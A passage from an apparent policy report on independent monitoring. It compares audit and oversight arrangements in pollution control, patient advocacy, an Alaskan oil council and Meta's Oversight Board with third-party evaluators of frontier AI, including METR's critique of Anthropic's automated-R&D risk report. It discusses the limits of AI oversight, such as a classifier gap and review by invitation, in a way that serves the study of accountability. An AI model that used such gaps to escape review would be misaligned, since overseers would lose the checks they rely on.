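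The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors choosing to join the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

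About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, puts the fall in emissions at 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator seldom acted harshly on smaller violations, so honest reports gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

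The researchers tested all the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect, but they thought the parts depended on each other. Without the checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee did not cover an honest audit. Random assignment brings *d* close to zero, because the plant cannot dismiss its auditor, and the checks raise *c*. There is also some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began.

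Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the change. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who began taking real measurements may have earned less per audit than before.

The arrangement that failed in Gujarat is common elsewhere. In every audit market Duflo and her coauthors knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. They cite John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who compared two teams within one credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

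Max Bazerman and other psychologists have argued that auditors closely involved with their clients cannot remain impartial even if they try. The Gujarat auditors changed quickly once their terms changed, which is encouraging, but many of them must have known that their readings were false. Someone who has gradually come to see risks as a company does may be harder to reform than someone who was inventing numbers.

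The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors they checked. According to 3ie, an organisation that publishes evaluations of development programmes, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

### Patient groups and drug companies

Nonprofits usually depend on donors rather than clients, and the donors are often companies with an interest in what the nonprofit does. In a 2017 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient organisations. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their governing board. These figures are minimums because they come from what the organisations had made public.

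Most of these groups do useful work, and a company that makes a cancer drug and a group for cancer patients often want the same thing. But the interests of funders and patients can conflict, as they did at the American Pain Foundation. It presented itself as a voice for people in chronic pain, but its guides for patients, journalists and policymakers played down the risk of addiction to opioid painkillers. In 2011 the news organisation ProPublica reported that drug and medical device companies had supplied 90% of the foundation's $5 million in funding the year before. The foundation closed in May 2012, as a Senate committee opened an investigation into opioid makers and the groups they paid.

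The foundation's staff may have believed everything they published, and many patients did have trouble getting treatment for severe pain. Companies could give money to people who already agreed with them, so that those people could afford staff, lawyers and leaflets while others could not. A conflict-of-interest policy would not catch this, because no individual changes their mind, but the public still hears a distorted version of what patients think.

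In 2017, Caleb Alexander, Dora Lin and colleagues examined organisations that had commented on a draft federal guideline telling doctors to prescribe opioids more cautiously. Groups funded by opioid makers were more likely to oppose it than groups with no industry money. The study can't show whether the money changed the groups' views or the companies chose groups that already held them, but the comments would look much the same either way.

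### The council that the oil industry pays for

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil. Residents set up the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council to monitor the oil terminal at Valdez and the tankers that use it. The council has since received most of its money from the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the terminal for oil companies. The council depends on the industry it monitors about as heavily as the American Pain Foundation did.

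It has nevertheless contradicted its funder. In the early 1990s, for example, it paid for research that challenged Alyeska's account of how much of the benzene in Valdez's air came from the terminal.

The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council has a contract with Alyeska, the pipeline operator, that guarantees its independence and gives it the same access to the terminal as government regulators. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, so Alyeska cannot wait for it to expire. Alyeska originally paid $2 million a year, and the two sides renegotiate the sum every three years, which gives the company some influence over the council's budget.

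The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limits how far Alyeska can use that influence, because the industry would gain very little by cutting off a troublesome council. The company can meet its obligations under the Act by funding the existing council for the life of the pipeline. If it stopped, the industry would have to pay for a statutory council instead, with a budget that rises with inflation. The government's approval of the companies' oil spill plans would depend on those payments.

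The council's member organisations, not Alyeska, choose its directors. They include towns in the path of the 1989 spill and groups representing Alaska Natives, commercial fishing, tourism and environmentalists. Every year the Coast Guard has to certify that the council still broadly represents the region and serves the purposes of the Act. The government could therefore remove the council's status if the industry took it over.

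The comparison with the American Pain Foundation suggests that the share of a monitor's income that comes from industry is a poor measure of its independence. It matters more whether the payer can choose the monitor, replace it or stop paying over unwelcome findings. But the two organisations' members also wanted different things. A fisherman in Cordova loses his living if a tanker spills its cargo, whereas a patient in pain wants the company's product. Good contract terms would probably do less to protect the independence of a group whose members already sided with the funder.

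### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust pays the Board's members and staff, so Meta cannot cut their pay over a ruling it dislikes.

Meta remains the only contributor, however, and can decide how much to add when the money runs low. It also picked many of the first members, although the Board now recruits its own. A founding member says in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026) that the arrangement has not compromised the Board's independence but is a vulnerability. Members have a stake in claiming that the Board is independent. The vulnerability is real, because no law obliges Meta to keep paying. The trust protects the Board from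 being punished for any one decision, but Meta could still let the money run out if it no longer wanted a Board.

### What AI evaluators disclose

METR, which evaluates frontier AI, relies on donations and now refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier said it was open to such gifts if they came from people who were not senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and said that fundraising limited its hiring, especially given what AI companies were offering.

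Transluce accepts money from employees of AI developers and publishes how much. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy lets Transluce sell evaluations to developers if it discloses that they paid, but it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and nobody with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse or dependant, may evaluate that developer's systems.

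These disclosures are better than those most patient organisations made, but the percentages don't show how many donors the money came from. A third of revenue from one donor creates far more dependence than the same amount from two hundred. The policy also counts people as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money, so somebody who left Anthropic last year with a large shareholding would not be included.

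The 32% could also give Transluce a reason to be harsh on Anthropic's competitors. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and a harsh report might please people whose wealth depends on Anthropic. To address this, the policy requires Transluce to disclose funding from the immediate competitors of any company it evaluates. There is no sign that such donors have influenced its findings, and many of them probably gave because they worry about AI.

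AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that when asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. Free use of models creates little dependence compared with a salary, and evaluators can hardly test models without it, but a company could still withdraw it.

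| Monitor | Who pays | Who chooses the monitor | What an unwelcome finding could cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The audited plant | The plant | The contract, and other clients |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | A central pool | The researchers, at random | Nothing if the finding was accurate |
| American Pain Foundation | Mostly drug and device companies | Donors decided whom to fund | Most of its income |
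| Prince William Sound council | Alyeska, under contract and law | Local member organisations | Perhaps a smaller increase in its budget |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | At first Meta, now the Board | Future contributions to the trust |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic | Future access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Donors, some of them employees of AI companies | OpenAI | The fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

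METR and Transluce have largely solved the problem of being paid by the companies they examine, but not the problem of how monitors are selected, which the Gujarat researchers treated as equally important.

### AEF-1 and its critics

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the open letter on embedded evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under it, the company may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must have a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators also fill in a checklist that lets readers compare reports. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the organisations that the standard governs also wrote it.

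Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members are not independent in any sense the public would recognise. By his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on money from an oil-funded charity.

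The comparison with an oil company's charity is fair as a test of appearances. METR applies a similar test to itself by asking staff to write down any conflicts in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. But an oil company's charity would presumably want lenient findings, while many of the donors who support AI evaluators fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their money is as likely to push an evaluator towards alarm as towards leniency, and it probably most affects which questions evaluators ask.

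People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he wrote a second, harsher post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He noted that the checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. It therefore misses somebody who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

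His examples include METR's assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator had discussed a job with the company but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR's answer was literally correct, and METR described the job talks elsewhere in the same report, but a regulator who collected only checklists would have missed the conflict.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator must, however, disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. Bak-Coleman found no public information on whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he did not claim that it did. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule. A panel member with ties to a competing product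 may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

He also argued that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. He is right about access, but no disclosure rule could deal with it, because every evaluator that works inside a company by invitation has this conflict and disclosing it would not help readers tell evaluators apart. The other gaps are easier to close. The Forum could extend the checklist to cover jobs, consulting and job offers over the past four years without forbidding anyone to work.

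A long ban on staff moving between companies and evaluators would shrink an already small profession. A shorter rule aimed at the worst case would do less damage. Evaluators could agree not to discuss jobs with a company while they are assessing it, or for some months afterwards.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised a different objection in September, before METR had published its assessment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it lacked independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The evidence on independence came from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards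 that apply to accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

METR states on its website that it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. The assessment it published in November also partly answers Gyges, because its conclusion was less comfortable than Anthropic's own. But METR's team was small for assessing a company of Anthropic's size. METR cannot resolve the question of authority, since only a law or a contract that Anthropic cannot end would give it a right to stay. Gyges also thought the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight, but the evidence fits equally well with a company that wants some scrutiny on terms it controls.

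Disclosure is the evaluators' main reply to all of these criticisms, and it only partly answers them. It lets readers discount a finding, but they cannot tell by how much. In Gujarat, everyone, including the regulator, already knew that the plants paid their auditors, and this did not make the reports more accurate.

### Pooled and public funding

Under several proposals, individual companies would no longer control the money that pays monitors. Brundage has suggested pooled funding from the industry. The founding member of Meta's Oversight Board proposed an industry-wide public interest fund modeled on the American Universal Service Fund, into which telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue to extend phone and internet service. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and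 accredit evaluators.

A voluntary pool weakens the companies' influence without removing it. If four companies contribute equally, any one of them can cut the budget by a quarter by leaving. All four also benefit from undemanding evaluators, so they may jointly put gentle pressure on the pool. A compulsory levy avoids the first problem and reduces the second, especially if a public body sets the rate. The Alaskan law comes close to this, because companies that fall out with their council must still pay for one.

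American nuclear regulation shows how a compulsory version can work. Plant operators pay fees that cover most of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at each plant. The inspectors work for the Commission, which moves them to another site after some years, and operators cannot choose their own. Bak-Coleman noted that embedded evaluation borrows from this model. So far, AI companies have adopted the practice of placing inspectors on site, but not the practice of having an outside body employ them.

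Before the financial crisis of 2008, American savings banks paid fees to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator that relied on them for its income. More than a tenth of that income came from Washington Mutual. Large lenders could switch regulators by changing their legal form, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the Office. Its staff were public officials whom no bank paid directly, but the Office still had an incentive to attract lenders. A pooled fund for AI evaluation could fail in the same way if each company picked its own evaluator from an approved list.

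The European Commission's AI Office is working out who should be on such a list. In July 2026 it held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a page introducing its October report on the workshop, explains that evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants had questions about how to score financial and management independence, and the Office may still change its views. A score could exclude evaluators with the worst conflicts of interest, but a company could still choose the most lenient one that passes unless somebody else assigns the evaluator.

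Government funding frees monitors from dependence on companies but makes them dependent on politicians. An administration could cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings hurt a favoured company, or press it to find fault with a company that had angered the administration. This danger is real in the United States, where the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute in early 2026 over military use of its models. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation. A levy that the government collects but cannot redirect, held in a fund with its own trustees, would reduce both kinds of dependence. It would not remove either, since somebody has to appoint the trustees.

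The fund would also have to pay enough for honest, competent audits. In Gujarat, the usual price of an audit was too low for anyone to do the job honestly, and evaluators of frontier AI compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. If the fund were too small, it would hire people who could not find the faults. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

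Any of these schemes could copy Gujarat's checks. A second evaluator, chosen at random, would repeat a sample of the first one's work with the same access, including to evidence the public never sees. This would cost much less than a full second assessment and would help catch both honest mistakes and lenient findings. The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. An engineering college can measure a chimney's sulphur dioxide emissions, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how close a company is to automating its own research. Two evaluators may disagree about that in good faith, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will write.

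## Whether outside monitoring changes conduct

Even an independent, well-paid and well-informed monitor can fail to change the conduct of the people it watches. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution, but they went to a regulator that could close factories. Other researchers have tested monitors with much less power behind them, such as villagers at a local clinic and volunteers who post complaints on social media. In most of these tests the researchers chose at random which places to monitor, so the monitoring probably caused the later differences between those places and the rest.

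### Two experiments in Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports an experiment with 50 rural health centres in Uganda. At half of the centres, local organisations gave residents a report card on their own clinic. Such cards show, for example, how often staff are absent and how often key medicines run out, alongside figures for other places. Residents and staff then met and agreed on what each side would do. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower in these communities than in the others, infants weighed more, and about 20% more outpatients were using the clinics.

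In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) copied the programme as closely as they could and tested it on 187 health centres in 16 districts. About 100 people came to the average community meeting. Staff and residents then drew up a joint "social contract", and facilitators returned every six months to check whether both sides had kept to it. Interviewers who did not know which health centres were in the programme followed 7,288 households and visited the centres unannounced. Before the programme began, they found 29% of staff at work.

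Twenty months after the first meetings, clinics in the programme scored 0.070 standard deviations higher on quality of care and 0.077 higher on patient satisfaction. Either change would move an average clinic from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Residents did not monitor the staff more closely or use the clinics more often, and their children were no healthier and no less likely to die. The sample was large enough to rule out effects as small as a tenth of a standard deviation on most of these outcomes.

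The small gains in care therefore came without extra pressure from the public. Raffler and colleagues think the programme affected the health workers directly. Staff saw their clinic's results next to the district average, and they may also have felt that they were being watched.

The researchers attribute the gap between the two studies mainly to improvements in Uganda's health in the meantime. Child mortality roughly halved between the national health surveys of 2006 and 2016. When fewer children die of causes that a basic clinic can prevent, improving the clinic saves fewer lives. The programme did reduce child deaths in the areas of the larger study with the lowest development and the highest initial child mortality. Three other teams had tested similar programmes, one of them in two countries, and across all six settings the effects were broadly larger where health had been worse at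 the start. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a subgroup and a handful of studies that also differed in other ways.

Chance may also have played a part. In a small study, an estimate must be large to be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too high. If the true effect were the same size as the study's standard error, the typical distance its estimates stray by luck, the study would find a significant positive effect about 17% of the time, and those estimates would average two and a half times the true effect. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, since Björkman, Svensson and Damien de Walque later found that the improvements had lasted for several years.

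The same three researchers also held the meetings without the report cards at some of another 25 dispensaries, bringing the total to the 75 in J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. Without information about staff performance, the meetings had no effect on care or health, since people need something to compare their clinic with to know what to ask for.

Neither Ugandan experiment gave residents power to fine or dismiss anyone. Clinics were also short of staff and medicines, and health workers' pay was low and irregular. A villager who learned that the clinic had run out of a drug could complain to a nurse, but the nurse could not buy more.

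### Forests, wells and rivers in six countries

Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources, such as fisheries and forests, found that communities that manage them well usually have somebody who monitors their use. But those communities had chosen to monitor, and they may already have been better organised. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, tested whether outsiders could introduce the practice. They ran coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, with monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and none in another 347.

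The programmes trained and paid residents to act as monitors. A policy brief of the same title by Purohit describes how they worked. Monitors recorded the state of a forest, a well or a stretch of water, and told their neighbours through leaflets or meetings. Outside Brazil and China, they also routinely reported to whoever managed the resource. The researchers measured things such as the electricity that well pumps used, the pollutants in the water and the area of forest lost, rather than relying on what residents said about their own behaviour.

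Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resources, and residents became somewhat better informed and more satisfied. It had the largest effect where overuse was worst. In five of the countries, at least 80% of communities kept monitoring in every quarter of the year. In Brazil many communities stopped, perhaps because the organisations running the programme were seldom there and some of the instruments could not be used everywhere. Residents became more willing to protect the resource in Liberia and less willing in Peru, so monitoring can change how much people take without making them care more.

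The trials lasted little more than a year, and the monitors were paid throughout. Nobody knows how many would have continued without pay. But communities that had not asked for monitors benefited from them, which suggests that the benefits Ostrom saw didn't arise only because the communities were already well organised.

### Complaints about Chinese factories

The largest effect on conduct came from an experiment in which the monitors found only violations that regulators could already see. China requires its biggest industrial polluters to install meters that send hourly emissions data to the authorities and to a public website. In 2019 more than a third of the firms with these meters still broke the limits at some point.

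Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned all 24,620 firms to three groups. When a firm in the first group broke a limit, the researchers did nothing. When a firm in the second group did, a volunteer complained privately, by calling the firm or contacting the local regulator through a hotline, website or direct message. When a firm in the third group did, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and tagged the regulator's official account. The private and public complaints used much the same wording. Over eight months in 2020, the volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations.

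Public complaints cut later violations by more than 60%, and private complaints cut them by about 25%. Among firms in the public complaint group, the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions fell by 12.2%, and a standard measure of water pollution fell by 3.7%. Most of the improvement came from firms that had often broken the rules before the experiment.

To test the effect of publicity separately, the researchers paid a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have had fewer than one on average. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site, and their written replies were twice as long. Ten likes is three or four times what such complaints usually get, though still very few.

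Officials at two local environmental bureaus said that local politicians often told them, unofficially, not to harm production or jobs, but that a pollution protest could end a career. A visible complaint was a sign that a protest was possible, so it gave officials who wanted to be lenient a reason to inspect, much as the threat of a third-party lawsuit does in tripartism.

Inspectors might have neglected other factories to deal with the complaints. To check, the researchers targeted 95% of the firms in some cities and 70% in others. Firms that nobody complained about did no worse in the heavily targeted cities. Sulphur dioxide in the air there was 3.5% lower, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

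Two features of the setting made success easier. Nearly all the large polluters that the researchers visited with inspectors already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save on running costs, so a firm could comply within a day. The regulator could also order improvements and fine a firm or shut it down if it didn't make them within a month. An official who doesn't fear unrest might not respond to the same ten likes.

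### Lawsuits under the Clean Water Act

American groups can sue as well as complain. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires any plant that discharges waste into a river to hold a permit, which usually sets numerical limits on the discharge. The plant must measure its own discharges and send the results to the government, and the public can read them. A citizen or group that finds a violation can sue after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently prosecuting the same case. The plant pays any penalty to the US Treasury, but a court can order it to cover the group's legal costs.

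Groups tend to sue the plants with the worst records, which inspectors already visit more often, so a simple comparison would credit the lawsuits with inspections that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, Langpap and Shimshack used differences between courts that make citizen suits more or less likely but, ideally, don't otherwise affect how regulators treat a plant. The method fails if the courts that favor citizen suits also make it easier for the government to win penalties. However, that error would make suits seem to increase government sanctions, and the study found that suits reduced sanctions while increasing monitoring by regulators.

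Regulators may have sensibly left a case to a group that was already pursuing it so that their own lawyers could work on other cases, or they may have been relieved that someone else was taking on an important local employer. The lawsuits alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Whether a firm faces a greater threat of punishment overall depends on how much the private suits add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government inspects a plant 25% more often but is 25% less likely to punish a violation it finds. The threat from the government falls to 1.25 × 0.75, or about 94% of what it was. While the group is suing, the plant still faces a greater threat overall if the suits more than make up for that drop. If the group runs out of money or moves to another river, and the regulator has got used to leaving penalties to others, the plant may face less of a threat than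 it did at the start. Langpap and Shimshack measured what regulators did, so their result does not show whether the rivers became cleaner.

### What made monitoring work

| Case | What the monitors could see | The standard | Who could act on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 50 clinics | Absent staff, missing medicines | Results of other clinics | Mainly the staff themselves | Large gains in care and health |
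| Uganda, 187 clinics | Much the same | District averages | Mainly the staff themselves | Small gains in care only |
| Six countries | Felled trees, wells, dirty water | Local rules, some stricter than others | Residents, often a management body | Modest fall in use |
| China, private complaints | Hourly emissions | Legal limits | Local regulator | Violations down about 25% |
| China, public complaints | Hourly emissions | Legal limits | Local regulator, with the public watching | Violations down more than 60% |
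| US citizen suits | Plants' own discharge records | Permit limits | Courts and regulators | More inspections, fewer government penalties |

Monitors did best when they could see the harm and compare it with a clear standard, when others could see the complaint, and when somebody had the power to act on it. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. The Chinese study deliberately varied publicity, and the Ugandan dispensary study compared meetings with and without performance information. No experiment gave an authority power in some places and withheld it in others, so the evidence for that condition comes from comparing countries and services that differ in many other ways.

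In the worked example about regulators and fines, detection deterred a firm only if findings led to penalties, which helps explain the pattern. In China, detection was already close to certain, and the volunteers raised the share of findings that had consequences. In Uganda, the report cards raised detection while the penalty stayed near zero, so any improvement there must have had other causes, such as professional pride.

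Monitoring also had the largest effect where conduct was worst, as in the dirtiest plants in Gujarat, the unhealthiest districts in Uganda, the most overused forests and wells, and the Chinese firms with the longest records of violations. An organisation that already behaves well has little to correct, so a monitor has not necessarily failed if it changes nothing there.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. People can see some of the harm, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but nobody outside a company can see whether its models are speeding up its own research. An evaluator with access has to check for that kind of risk on everyone else's behalf. The standard is often a threshold the company wrote itself, and its own employees may disagree about what it means. Publicity is easier to get, since newspapers and politicians read evaluators' reports. The authority to act is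 the weakest part. In the EU, the Commission can investigate a model after an alert from its scientific panel, but METR has mostly delivered its criticisms of Anthropic to the company itself.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it.

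Most of Anthropic's tests of what Opus 4.6 could do unsupervised had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 40% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Only the second estimate would support a claim that the risk was very low.

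METR also thought that the wording could steer people. Employees read in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold and one had not answered directly.

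METR also doubted that employees can judge this well, since software developers in its earlier experiments had misjudged how much AI affected their own work.

Two of METR's objections were to the argument itself. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, on the assumption that models would automate it before they automated, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted the company to argue for it. The more serious objection was that the report ruled out only full automation of AI research, while AI could speed research up dramatically well before that. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

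METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original, which judged Anthropic's report as first written.

### What Anthropic changed

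The difference between the two versions shows the review's direct effect. METR removed two of its nine objections because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. One concerned the miscounted survey answer, which METR had rated a significant problem, and the other was minor. Seven objections remained, four of them significant. Rewriting could not fix some of the seven, since Anthropic could not go back and give the 16 employees a better set of answers to choose from.

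METR recommended that future surveys question more people, use neutral wording and include an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%. It also asked Anthropic to report measures that would reveal sooner when progress is speeding up, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on research.

The timing of METR's official review limited what else it could change. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions on 27 April. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months, and the review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger Anthropic model. A Chinese factory that has broken a limit can switch its equipment back on the next morning, whereas a review that arrives after a release can improve the next report but is too late to affect the decision the current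 report defended.

Anthropic's report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users or developers went through a similar process. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. Outside review visibly changed what Anthropic wrote in one case and may have done so in the other. Neither review reports that Anthropic delayed a model, restricted it or added a safeguard as a result.

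The August report may show a slower kind of influence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was now discussing the danger of AI accelerating research without fully automating it, which METR had accused it of missing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

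METR's criticism could have caused this change, but so could other things. The models had become stronger, and Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. A company whose research is visibly speeding up would probably have mentioned it without outside pressure. Anthropic had also been watching for signs of acceleration in February, and showed METR some of the results in confidence. The review may have persuaded the company to publish something it was already measuring.

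METR's dispute with Anthropic over how to word the August speedup probably did not prompt METR's longer assessment inside the company, because that assessment began two days before the risk report came out.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. One of these disclosures shows the limits of review by invitation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reported that a classifier for screening dangerous material had a gap for chemical and biological weapons that went unnoticed for eleven months. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on those weapons, so its review could not have caught the fault. An evaluator that checks only a report's arguments will rarely find out whether such a classifier works.

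### What a few voluntary reviews can't show

Slough and her colleagues introduced monitors from outside because communities that choose monitoring may differ from those that don't. The same problem affects every review of an AI company so far. A company that invites METR may be unusually willing to listen, which would make outside review look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Or it may already be more careful than its competitors, so that reviewing it changes little and understates what monitors could do at a careless company. Nobody can tell from Anthropic's behaviour which error is larger.

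There are also too few cases to tell whether outside reviews change conduct. Suppose three reviews all left a company's safety measures unchanged. If each review independently had a 63% chance of changing them, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.37³). So three failures would not rule out, at the usual 95% level, that reviews lead to changes more often than not. Three successes would likewise not rule out that reviews usually fail. Repeated reviews of one company by the same evaluator are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than reviews of three separate companies.

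Published reviews may be an unrepresentative sample, since a company may be able to block others. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the February review, which METR said it wanted to replace with a right to make redactions only. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. METR could also tell the public from the start that it was reviewing the report, so a review that never appeared would have raised questions. This protects against suppression only when people know that a review has begun.

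Outside reviewers may also influence a company before they write anything. Employees who know that METR will read a report may check their figures more carefully, drop a weak argument or decide against a risky release. None of this would appear in a list of METR's objections, and it could easily be a larger effect than that of the objections themselves. The Chinese experiment tested for something similar by checking whether firms that received no complaints behaved better in cities where most other firms received them. Nobody can make that comparison for AI, because no company closely resembles Anthropic but lacks outside reviewers.

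Evaluators could collect better evidence without a large experiment. Companies produce many test results and safeguards for each model, and an evaluator could choose at random which ones to examine in depth. After six months it could compare how many faults the company had fixed in the examined group and the rest. A second evaluator would have to search both groups in the same way at the end. Otherwise the examined group would look worse simply because the first evaluator had searched it more closely. Publishing some findings immediately and others after a delay would also show whether publicity makes a company fix faults faster, as it made Chinese regulators inspect more often.

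Even a public list of each objection, what the company did about it, and when, would be an improvement. METR's two versions of the February review nearly do this for one document. They give a date for every step and identify the objections that survived, so a reader of Anthropic's next report can check whether the survey still offers "less than 50%" as its lowest answer.

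## Who answers when many bodies share oversight

A public list of objections can show that a company ignored a warning, but somebody still has to respond. If a regulator, an auditor and a nonprofit all watch the same company, each can reasonably expect another to act.

### Many hands

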